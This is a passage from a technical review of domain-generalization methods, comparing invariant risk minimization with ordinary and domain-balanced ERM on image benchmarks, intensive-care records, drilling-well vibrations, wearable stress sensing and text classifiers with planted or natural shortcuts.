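Another possible explanation is that the penalty makes a deep network harder to train. DomainBed searches the same penalty weights and warm-up lengths for V-REx as for IRM. Under source-domain selection, V-REx averaged 33.6% on DomainNet, close to IRM's 33.9%, and was within 2.5 points of IRM on each of the six domains. Because the two methods measure invariance differently, their similar drops in accuracy suggest a shared cause, such as very large penalty weights.

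DomainNet's many classes may make this worse. With the default of 32 images per source domain, a training step includes fewer than a tenth of the 345 classes from each domain. The penalty then compares domains on largely different classes. This explanation is plausible, but DomainBed did not test it.

### Freezing the features

If the penalty does its damage while the network is learning features, freezing the features should reduce the gap. Behnam and Wang trained small classifiers on frozen ImageNet features from a ResNet-18. They used oracle selection, so the table compares their averages with DomainBed's oracle results.

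| Collection | Fixed features: ERM | Fixed features: IRM | DomainBed: ERM | DomainBed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 66.4 | 63.0 |

With fixed features, the two methods score almost the same on individual domains too. The largest gaps are a 1.0-point lead for IRM on Caltech101 and a 0.9-point lead for ERM on OfficeHome's art domain. These figures are averages over five runs, without error bars.

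The agreement may only reflect Behnam and Wang's experimental setup. They chose penalty weights from 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. If IRM was limited to the same weights, its penalty may have been too weak to change much. On their version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 21.3% on the reversed domain and ERM scored 27.2%, with standard deviations above 11 points, so IRM showed no sign of removing the shortcut. Fixed features also limit what any method can do. ERM reached only 37.6% on the sketches in PACS, compared with 82.7% in DomainBed.

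They fine-tuned the whole network in one case, with photographs from PACS held out, and ERM scored 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. But the gap between the two methods on that domain was only 0.3 points in DomainBed with oracle selection, so freezing could not have removed much of a difference. They did not test on DomainNet.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the source domains with ERM, froze its features, and trained only the last layer with different methods. Their plain ERM weights domains by size, and they added a reweighted version, domain-balanced ERM, that corrects for this. The whole-network columns below show DomainBed's results with source-domain selection. Rosenfeld and colleagues followed DomainBed's procedure with fewer random settings but do not name the selection rule beside their results, so only comparisons within each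 half of the table are safe.

| Held-out domain | Whole network: ERM | Whole network: IRM | Last layer: pooled ERM | Last layer: domain-balanced ERM | Last layer: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 58.1 | 48.5 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Infographics | 18.8 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Paintings | 46.7 | 38.3 | 44.7 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Quick drawings | 12.2 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Photographs | 59.6 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
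| Sketches | 49.8 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Average | 40.9 | 33.9 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

On frozen features, IRM beats pooled ERM on five of the six domains, by 1.9 points on average. Domain-balanced ERM gains almost exactly as much and is within 0.2 points of IRM on every domain. IRM's advantage over pooled ERM therefore seems to come from weighting the domains equally, and the invariance penalty adds nothing measurable.

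More importantly for DomainBed's result, IRM's seven-point deficit is gone. This suggests that the deficit arises while the penalty is shaping the features, not because IRM picks a worse classifier given good features. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM may learn worse features or may be harder to optimise in a deep network.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues retrained the last layer on top of ERM's features, using additional labelled images from the held-out domain, which methods for unseen domains may not use. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same additional images. Features pretrained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the source domains gave worse results. On these collections, ERM's main weakness on a new domain therefore seems to be the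 final classifier rather than the features, while IRM's penalty in DomainBed acts on the entire network.

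## Hospitals, drilling wells and other naturally occurring domains

Researchers constructed the domains in DomainBed's image datasets, whereas hospitals, drilling wells and people differ naturally. Some of these natural domains supply many times more data than others. IRM has beaten ERM on drilling data and measurements of stress, but not on text from different reviewers and annotators. Its gains are mostly small, and the experiments behind them often changed other things besides the invariance penalty.

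### Four intensive-care databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared six training methods on intensive-care records from the Netherlands (AUMCdb), Switzerland (HiRID) and the United States (eICU and MIMIC IV). They did not test IRM, and the most similar method in the study was V-REx, which penalises differences between the source domains' losses. The others were ERM, CORAL, group DRO, Fishr and MLDG. Fishr makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains, while MLDG holds out some source domains during training to simulate testing on unseen domains.

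Once per stay, the models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care. For acute kidney injury and sepsis, they predicted each hour whether the condition would begin within the next six hours. The table gives the number of eligible stays for each task and the share in which the event occurred.

| Database | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 10,535 (15.8%) | 20,290 (18.6%) | 18,184 (4.2%) |
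| HiRID | 12,859 (8.2%) | 31,772 (23.2%) | 29,894 (6.6%) |
| eICU | 113,382 (5.5%) | 164,791 (37.9%) | 123,864 (4.7%) |
| MIMIC IV | 52,045 (7.3%) | 66,032 (41.7%) | 67,056 (5.6%) |

The rule for labelling a patient as septic also differed between databases. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by infection. In AUMCdb and MIMIC IV, the evidence of infection had to include both a course of antibiotics and a laboratory culture. HiRID and eICU had no usable culture data, so antibiotics alone were enough. The same patient could therefore count as septic in one database but not in another, which is a form of posterior drift.

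Rockenschaub and colleagues held out each database in turn and trained on the other three, weighted equally. They tried ten random settings per method and chose among them using source-domain data. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the event than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Event | Held-out database | ERM | CORAL | V-REx | Fishr | MLDG | Group DRO |
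|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AUMCdb | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| | HiRID | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.679 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| | eICU | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.826 |
| | MIMIC IV | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.690 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.856 |
| | HiRID | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.730 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
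| | eICU | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| | MIMIC IV | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.825 | 0.833 |
| Sepsis | AUMCdb | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.562 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| | HiRID | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.616 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| | eICU | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.672 | 0.596 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| | MIMIC IV | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.728 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.785 |

No method consistently beat ERM. Group DRO came closest, averaging 0.787 against ERM's 0.786, and was significantly better in two of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in none. V-REx had the largest single improvement over ERM, scoring 0.754 against 0.683 for kidney injury in HiRID, but it scored 0.05 to 0.15 lower than ERM on the same task in the other three databases.

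V-REx and Fishr may have done badly because of the range of penalty weights searched. Rockenschaub and colleagues drew the weights for both methods from 100 to 10,000, whereas DomainBed's range for V-REx starts at 0.1, so their search never included a weak penalty that would have left the model close to ERM. V-REx also aims for equal losses across domains, which is an odd goal when an event is twice as common in one database as in another.

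Small leads in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Rockenschaub and colleagues report a second set of ERM results for predicting death, apparently from the same set-up, and the two sets differ by up to 0.008. That difference is similar in size to MLDG's leads over ERM on the same task, which are 0.004 to 0.010.

Differences between hospitals mattered more than most differences between methods. A model trained on HiRID scored 0.826 for kidney injury on that database, compared with 0.683 for ERM trained on the other three. Models trained on several databases also often overestimated risk in the held-out one. AUROC does not detect this because it depends only on how patients are ranked.

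### Vibrations in unseen wells

A drill bit sometimes jams and spins loose repeatedly, in a damaging vibration called stick-slip. Sensors near the bit can measure it, but they are expensive. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) instead predicted the vibration's severity from one minute of surface measurements, such as torque and the weight on the bit. Their severity index is the difference between the bit's highest and lowest rotation speeds in that minute, divided by its average speed.

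Each well is a domain. The training data came from six wells in four drilling fields, and the test data came from three wells in two other fields. All six training wells turned sideways at depth, while two of the test wells were vertical.

Yahia and colleagues compared an ordinary network with IRM and with an adversarial method, which trains the features so that a second network cannot identify which well they came from. The errors below measure the distance between the predicted and true severity curves after allowing for small shifts in time. Each is an average over five training runs, and lower is better. For the last column, the team retrained part of the ordinary network on the first 10% of labelled data from the test well.

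| Test well | Ordinary network | IRM | Adversarial method | Ordinary network, fine-tuned on the test well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM reduced the error on all three wells, by 12%, 7% and 7%. Yahia and colleagues also report that their models detected 60% of severe vibrations, compared with 20% for the ordinary network. These are among the clearest results in IRM's favour on data not designed around a shortcut, although the paper does not report how much the five runs varied.

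It is less clear that the invariance penalty caused the improvement. Compared with the ordinary network, the IRM network had an extra block of layers for turning features into a prediction. Yahia and colleagues also tuned the network's depth and regularisation on the adversarial method and then kept those values, so they did not tune the ordinary network separately. They tried IRM with a penalty weight of 0.01, close to the proper control of zero, but they report test errors only for the weight they selected.

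That weight was 1, chosen from 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000 by prediction error. At this weight the penalty is mild. If the model's predictions for a well are all near 0.5 and all too high by the same percentage, the penalty adds about as much to the loss as the squared error does. This would discourage predictions that are systematically too high in one well and too low in another, but it would not prevent the model from using a useful shortcut.

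An ordinary network fine-tuned on a little labelled data from the new well beat IRM on two wells and tied with it on the third. None of the methods can recover information that never reaches the surface. In one stretch of drilling, friction damped the vibration on its way up, so the surface torque stayed steady and the adversarial model predicted a severity of 0.14 when the true value was 0.87. Friction varies along a well and between wells, so identical surface readings can correspond to different severities.

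### Stress in people the model has not met

Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, treat each person as a domain. They recorded heart rate, sweating, skin temperature and movement with wristbands, and trained networks to tell from 30 seconds of data whether the wearer was doing a calm task or a stressful one, such as public speaking. Their volunteers were 46 healthy people and 25 people with opioid use disorder, whom they recorded before or after the daily dose of methadone. They also used WESAD, a public data set of 15 people whom other researchers put under stress in a laboratory.

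The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on calm and stressful periods, so guessing scores 50%. Nobody appears in both the training and test data of the same group. "Pruned ERM" is a network trained without an invariance penalty, from which Xiao and colleagues removed the least important weights.

| Trained on | Tested on | ERM | IRM | Pruned ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 healthy people | Other healthy people | 76.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
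| | Patients before methadone | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| | Patients after methadone | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Patients before methadone | Others before methadone | 74.5 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| | Healthy people | 70.8 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| | Patients after methadone | 62.6 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| 12 people in WESAD | Others in WESAD | 87.7 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| | Healthy people | 69.1 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| | Patients before methadone | 53.1 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
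| | Patients after methadone | 55.6 | 61.9 | 67.6 |

IRM beats ERM in nine of the ten rows, by up to 6.3 points, and trails by 0.1 in the other. Two of the three smallest gaps between the methods are on new people from the training group. On an unfamiliar group, IRM always leads by at least 1.5 points, which is consistent with its aim of finding relationships that hold for everyone.

But pruning also helps, even though it doesn't compare people. On unfamiliar groups, pruned ERM beats IRM in five of seven tests and comes within about 0.1 points of it in the other two. Part of IRM's advantage here may therefore be ordinary resistance to overfitting, as Qiao and Low's work on mislabelled images would suggest. Xiao and colleagues searched over network settings but do not report IRM's penalty weight or how much results varied between runs. Some test groups also have only about 15 sessions.

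Their method combines the two ideas. It starts from a network trained with IRM, identifies which weights matter for each person, and keeps only those that matter for everyone. Further rounds of training then let the network relearn what it lost. Trained on healthy people, this network scored 71.8% on patients before methadone and 78.2% after, higher than every other method they tried.

For all of these models, Xiao and colleagues also expressed each new person's measurements relative to that person's first three windows from a calm period, which together cover about a minute. This is a simple way to give a model information about its domain, and it meant that ERM's inputs already reflected whether a fast pulse was normal for the wearer.

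### When the right label depends on the domain

Other researchers have made such information an explicit input. In *Domain Generalization* (originally subtitled *A Tale of Two ERMs*), Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that pooled ERM is hard to beat mainly because most benchmarks use images, where the shift is covariate shift. They expect pooled ERM to do worse under posterior drift, as when annotators disagree about the same sentence.

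They cite WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, as another case where ERM has proved hard to beat. One of its tasks is to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, with each reviewer treated as a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. On the WILDS leaderboard, ERM averaged 72.0% accuracy, CORAL 71.1%, IRM 70.3% and group DRO 70.0%.

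WILDS also ranks methods by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that predictions are less accurate for only a tenth of reviewers. ERM scored 54.2% on this measure and IRM 52.4%. The test set averages 75 reviews per person, so the 1.8-point gap equals little more than one review by one reviewer. ERM's 1.7-point lead in average accuracy is more convincing. These scores alone don't separate the effect of IRM's penalty from the effect of how often training sampled each reviewer.

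ERM outperformed IRM on the Amazon data, even though reviewers who write much the same thing may give different numbers of stars. This does not fit a simple version of the argument, in which ERM leads only under covariate shift. Zhu and colleagues, who point out the difference between reviewers, have a theory that explains the result. Both methods face the same limit because neither uses any information about the reviewer.

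Write $x$ for the input and $m$ for some information about the domain, such as an annotator's age. ERM and IRM both produce a predictor $f(x)$. Domain-informed ERM minimises the same average loss but produces a predictor $f(x,m)$. Let $R^*_{\mathrm{pool}}$ be the lowest error rate that any $f(x)$ can reach on average over new domains drawn at random, and $R^*_{\mathrm{DI}}$ the lowest for any $f(x,m)$. Zhu and colleagues prove that

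$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf 1\{f^*_{\mathrm{pool}}(X)\neq f^*_{\mathrm{DI}}(X,M)\}\big]\ \le\ R^*_{\mathrm{pool}}-R^*_{\mathrm{DI}}\ \le\ \mathbb{P}\big(f^*_{\mathrm{pool}}(X)\neq f^*_{\mathrm{DI}}(X,M)\big).$$

Here $f^*_{\mathrm{pool}}$ and $f^*_{\mathrm{DI}}$ are the best predictors of each kind. The margin $\gamma$ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given both the input and the domain information. The proof compares the two predictors case by case. They differ in accuracy only where they disagree. There, the informed predictor picks the most likely label and the pooled predictor picks the second most likely or a less likely one, so the informed predictor's probability of being correct is higher by at least $\gamma$ and at most 1.

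Suppose half of all annotators call a certain joke offensive 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. Suppose also that $m$ identifies which half an annotator belongs to. Any answer based on the joke alone is wrong half the time, while the informed predictor is wrong 10% of the time. The two predictors disagree in half of all cases, with a margin of 0.8, so by the theorem the gain is between 0.4 and 0.5. The actual gain is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the lower bound.

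If the best answer never depends on $m$, as under covariate shift, both bounds are zero. The theorem also limits IRM, because its predictor is a function of $x$ too. With enough domains and data, domain-balanced ERM approaches $R^*_{\mathrm{pool}}$, the lowest average error possible for a predictor that uses only $x$. IRM can still do better than ERM when there are few source domains, or when the worst domain matters more than the average.

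Zhu and colleagues tested domain-informed ERM on three tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Task | Network | ERM | IRM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgements of sentiment | BERT | 49.1 | 48.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon star ratings | DistilBERT | 72.0 | 70.3 | – |
| Amazon star ratings | nomic-embed | 72.2 | – | 73.4 |
| PACS pictures | DINOv3, small | 91.7 | – | 93.3 |
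| PACS pictures | CLIP, large | 98.6 | – | 98.6 |

In the sentiment task, 1,481 annotators rated 59,235 training sentences on a five-point scale, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. Domain-informed ERM, which took the annotator's profile as input along with each sentence, raised accuracy by 41 points. IRM's accuracy was one point below ERM's.

A gain that large warrants some caution. A profile contains twelve details, including age, income, politics and where the person grew up, which together could nearly identify an individual. Zhu and colleagues describe the Amazon test reviewers as unseen, but they don't say this about the 878 annotators in the sentiment test. If some of those annotators also labelled training sentences, the model may have learned their habits, which would not help it predict how a new person would label a sentence.

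In another experiment, they froze the language model, joined its summary of the sentence to a summary of the profile, and trained only a classifier on top. Adding the profile raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4% with a linear classifier, and from 55.1% to 78.5% with a small neural network. To benefit much from the profile, the model has to use it to interpret each sentence. A linear classifier can only use it to make its predictions for an annotator more positive or negative across all sentences.

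For the Amazon reviews, the extra information was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. The gain was only 1.2 points, about the same as the reported uncertainty in ERM's score (1.1). Accuracy at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Perhaps a reviewer's style reveals little about how generous they are with stars, or 20 reviews are too few to show it.

The PACS gains are also small, and they disappear with the largest CLIP model. The theory predicts this for covariate shift, where domain information helps only if the model is too limited to handle every style with one rule.

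Domain-informed ERM needs no labels from the new domain, but when it predicts it needs either a description of that domain, such as an annotator's profile or "a pencil sketch", or a sample of unlabelled inputs. Neither is available for the first review by an anonymous customer. Unlabelled data also does not guarantee improvement. Zhu and colleagues cite a large 2022 study extending WILDS, in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to beat a strong ERM baseline.

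In the intensive-care study, the definition of sepsis would be natural domain information. The definition required a culture in two databases but not in the other two, so whichever database is held out, one of the source databases has the same rule. Rockenschaub and colleagues did not give their models this information.

### Did the large sources help ERM?

None of these studies trained the same model once with domains weighted by size and once with equal weights, so none directly tested whether large source domains give ERM its advantage. Zhu and colleagues' formula for pooled ERM weights domains equally, and so did the intensive-care study. In that study, group DRO changed the weights during training, but based them on each database's loss rather than its size. In the stress study, the volunteers in each group followed the same protocol, so they probably contributed similar amounts of data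 and the choice of weights would have made little difference.

In the drilling study, some of the difference between the IRM network and the ordinary one may come from how each weighted the wells, which could have favoured either network. IRM's objective adds up the losses well by well, whereas the ordinary network minimised squared error, apparently over all the data together. One of the six source wells supplied 49% of the training sequences, and counting each well equally would cut its weight to 17%. It would also raise the combined weight of three wells from a single field from 19% to 50%, so weighting wells equally is far from weighting fields equally.

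The intensive-care results contain a hint that equal weights can hurt. Rockenschaub and colleagues also trained models on one database at a time, with these AUROCs for kidney injury:

| Held-out database | Three sources, equal weights | eICU only | MIMIC IV only | AUMCdb only | HiRID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.884 | – | 0.704 |
| HiRID | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.645 | – |
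| eICU | 0.804 | – | 0.842 | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| MIMIC IV | 0.835 | 0.848 | – | 0.766 | 0.641 |

In every row, a model trained on one large American database beat ERM trained on all three sources. The American data also worked better than the other European database when the held-out hospital was European, so the similarity between American hospitals doesn't fully explain the result. With eICU held out, equal weighting gave two thirds of the total weight to the two small databases, which produced the worst models when used alone. Weighting by number of stays would have raised MIMIC IV's share from 33% to 56% and might have produced a better model.

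For sepsis, by contrast, ERM with equal weights beat the best single-database model on all four held-out databases, by 0.014 to 0.024, so the small databases seem to have contributed something the large ones lacked.

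## Text classifiers with planted and natural shortcuts

The studies of hospitals, drilling wells and reviewers did not isolate the effect of IRM's penalty. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues came closer by comparing ERM and IRM on text, with two source domains of equal size and the same small classifier. In their nine main settings, IRM did better than ERM whenever the shortcut reversed and worse whenever it held.

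### Nine ways to mislead a text classifier

DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, turns each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only one linear layer to make predictions from these numbers. Each of the two source domains supplies half of the training texts, so pooled ERM is also domain-balanced.

The three tasks are to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belongs to (AG News), and whether a plot description is of a thriller or a romance (IMDB). Each data set has between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. For each task, Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut in three ways:

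- **Generated by the label.** The label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they insert before common words like "the" throughout the text. It matches the label in 70% of texts in one source domain, 90% in the other, and none in the test domain.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable changes some of the labels and also determines the inserted word. The word misreports the hidden variable 1% of the time in one source domain, 10% in the other, and always in the test domain.
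- **Selection bias.** They insert nothing, but favour texts in which an existing feature goes with the label, such as a high star rating with a helpful review, or a certain length with a topic or genre. These texts make up 70% and 90% of the source domains and none of the test domain.

In the first version, they also flip 20% of the training labels before choosing the words, as in Colored MNIST. On average, the inserted word then matches the training labels about as often as a perfect reader of the text would. A linear layer on frozen features is less accurate than a perfect reader, so ERM can lower its training loss by using the word.

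The table gives accuracy on new texts that resemble the source domains, and on texts where the shortcut reverses.

| Shortcut | Task | Familiar: ERM | Familiar: IRM | Reversed: ERM | Reversed: IRM | Reversed share for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 9% |
| | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 10% |
| | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 4% |
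| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 21% |
| | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 20% |
| | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 24% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 24% |
| | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 36% |
| | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 14% |

IRM loses 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar texts and gains 6.9 to 58.1 points under reversal. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of reversed texts at which the two methods have the same overall accuracy. If IRM loses $L$ points on familiar texts and gains $G$ on reversed ones, this share is $L/(L+G)$. On Amazon reviews with a label-generated shortcut, it is $5.6/(5.6+55.5)$, or 9%.

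These shares are rough. On AG News with the label-generated shortcut, IRM scores higher on reversed texts than on familiar ones, which suggests that the familiar texts still have some flipped labels.

### The domain gap and label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues tested how different the source domains must be by keeping the shortcut's average agreement with the label at 85% and varying the gap in agreement between the domains. For confounding, they varied the error rate of the inserted word instead. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy on reversed texts tended to rise as the gap widened. Choe, Ham and Park had found the same on Colored MNIST.

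Label noise mattered mainly to ERM. These are accuracies on reversed texts, from single training runs averaged over two shortcut strengths, with $\lambda=100$ for IRM:

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 41.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| | AG News | 80.7 | 30.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| | IMDB | 51.6 | 7.5 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
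| Selection bias | Amazon | 55.5 | 27.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| | AG News | 75.4 | 36.6 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| | IMDB | 54.2 | 12.6 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

With clean labels, ERM beat IRM by 7.4 points on AG News even though the inserted word always pointed to the wrong topic. The articles were informative enough for ERM to classify them largely without the word. Similarly, Qiao and Low found that IRM had no advantage on Colored MNIST until they added label noise.

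### The penalty weight came from the test domain

Grunenwald and colleagues tried penalty weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125, and chose 100 because it did well on the reversed texts. This is oracle selection, so IRM's scores are somewhat inflated, but it can't explain most of the gains for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias. With 20% label noise, even the worst of the four weights beat ERM by at least 19 points in all six of those settings.

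As on Colored MNIST, choosing by accuracy on familiar data would have favoured ERM, here in all nine settings.

The search for $\lambda$ also casts doubt on the confounding results, because ERM beat IRM on confounded data for every task, noise level and penalty weight in that search. On AG News with 20% noise, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM with $\lambda=100$ scored 77.0% in the search, but the main results give 24.4% and 69.9%. Grunenwald and colleagues write that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM, which doesn't fit their own figures. The search may have used a different version of the confounded test. Until they explain the discrepancy, IRM's three wins on confounded data are less secure than its other six.

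### Gender as a shortcut for profession

Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Here the shortcut is already in the text, because names and pronouns reveal gender, and some professions have far more men or women than others. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physicians from nurses.

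They still controlled the strength of the shortcut. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one source domain and 80% in the other. It never matched in the test domain, so all the nurses there were men. They also flipped 25% of the training labels.

Across ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43.35% accuracy and IRM 78.78%. IRM led on every pair, by between 6.6 and 57.1 points, although the smallest lead, on disc jockeys and paralegals, varied too much between runs to be meaningful. IRM's average lead was 43.9 points on the five pairs with similar biographies and 26.9 on the five with very different ones. Similar professions give a classifier fewer clues other than gender, so it is more likely to rely on gender. On the most similar pair, attorneys and paralegals, ERM scored 8.4% and IRM 47.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

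In a six-profession version, ERM reached 70.6% under full reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. This comes from a single run, and there is no IRM result to compare it with.

The penalty weight for the ten pairs was 1,000, ten times the earlier value. The paper doesn't explain how this weight was chosen. It also doesn't report accuracy on familiar biographies for these pairs, so we can't calculate how common reversals must be for IRM to be more accurate overall than ERM. In the original collection, most nurses are women, so using gender would often help a classifier.

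### Actor names, where ERM wins overall

The clearest win for ERM comes from film reviews. The ActorCorr data set comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which used software to find actors' names in IMDB reviews and replace them with chosen ones. Grunenwald and colleagues put Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. They swapped in names at a rate of 5%, and the name matched the review's sentiment every time in one source domain and 85% of the time in the other.

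They then tested each review in its original form, with the name that agrees with its sentiment, and with the one that misleads. These are the accuracies with $\lambda=100$:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name misleads | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three pooled | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM is much steadier, but ERM has the higher pooled score. The pooled score depends on how many reviews of each kind the test contains. If a share $p$ of reviews have a name that agrees and a share $q$ have one that misleads, IRM's lead in points is

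$$9.7q-14.4p-4.3(1-p-q),$$

which is positive only if $q$ exceeds about $0.31+0.72p$. Even if no names agree, IRM needs 31% of reviews to contain a misleading name. If every review has one name or the other, it needs 60%. With misleading names in 5% of reviews and no agreeing ones, ERM would still lead by 3.6 points. IRM protects against a rare mistake here by doing worse on nearly all the other reviews.

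A weaker penalty largely avoids that drawback. The last two columns show by how many points a misleading name lowers accuracy on each kind of review.

| Method | Pooled accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda=10$ | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, $\lambda=25$ | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, $\lambda=50$ | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
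| IRM, $\lambda=75$ | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda=100$ | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At $\lambda=10$, IRM led ERM by 0.6 points, which could be chance with three runs each. It also led by 0.9 points when the names appeared in 10% of training reviews and by 0.7 points when they appeared in 25%, so a mild penalty may help slightly.

At $\lambda=100$, putting Adam Sandler into a positive review makes the model more likely to call it positive, the opposite of the pattern in the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues' summary measure averages the two losses, so the negative loss partly cancels the positive one, and the resulting 4.9 points appears to be the best in the table. The average absolute effect of a misleading name is 10.0 points at $\lambda=100$ and 6.3 at $\lambda=75$. The strongest penalty therefore made the model more sensitive to the names as well as less accurate. Grunenwald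 and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT already had different associations with the two actors, so a single penalty suppresses the two cues at different rates.

The best penalty weight also depends on how common the shortcut is. With names in 25% of training reviews, $\lambda=50$ gave higher pooled accuracy than ERM (72.8% versus 71.7%), and a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 11.5 points instead of 29.1.

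None of this explains why IRM does worse on the original reviews. One reason may be what Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call "over-invariance" in *DivIL*: a strong penalty also suppresses useful stable features. In a simulation with eight stable features, they found that networks trained with IRMv1 or V-REx responded much more weakly to some than to others. The simulation did not include ERM, which might have shown the same pattern, so it is only suggestive evidence that the penalty was responsible.

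### Smaller gains when the whole network learns

Freezing the features makes for a clean comparison, but it also prevents any damage the penalty could do to the language model during training. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov trained all of BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and found much smaller gains on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

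Dranker and colleagues built two domains of equal size that differed in the strength of a known shortcut, much as the 2026 study did. Grunenwald and colleagues incorrectly describe the domains as natural genres. In one experiment, Dranker and colleagues added an artificial marker to the second sentence of each pair that matched the label 70% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. In two more, they used shortcuts already in the data. Certain wording in the second sentence, such as a negation, often signals a contradiction, and heavy word overlap often signals that one sentence follows from the other. To measure these cues, they trained a separate model on the cue alone, then used its predictions to sort sentence pairs by whether the cue helps, misleads or is unclear.

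| Shortcut | Test pairs | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial marker | Marker right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| | Marker right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| | Marker always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Wording of second sentence | Cue helps | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| | No clear cue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| | Cue misleads | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap | Cue helps | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| | No clear cue | 85.2 | 83.8 |
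| | Cue misleads | 62.7 | 64.1 |

(The overlap rows are F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, and the others are accuracies.)

IRM again beats ERM only where the shortcut fails. The two methods tie when the artificial marker is right about 63% of the time. For the wording cue, the same calculation as for the actor names shows that IRM would lead overall only if at least 42% of pairs were misleading, or at least 71% if every pair had a cue. IRM's 1.4-point lead on pairs with misleading word overlap is well within the variation between runs.

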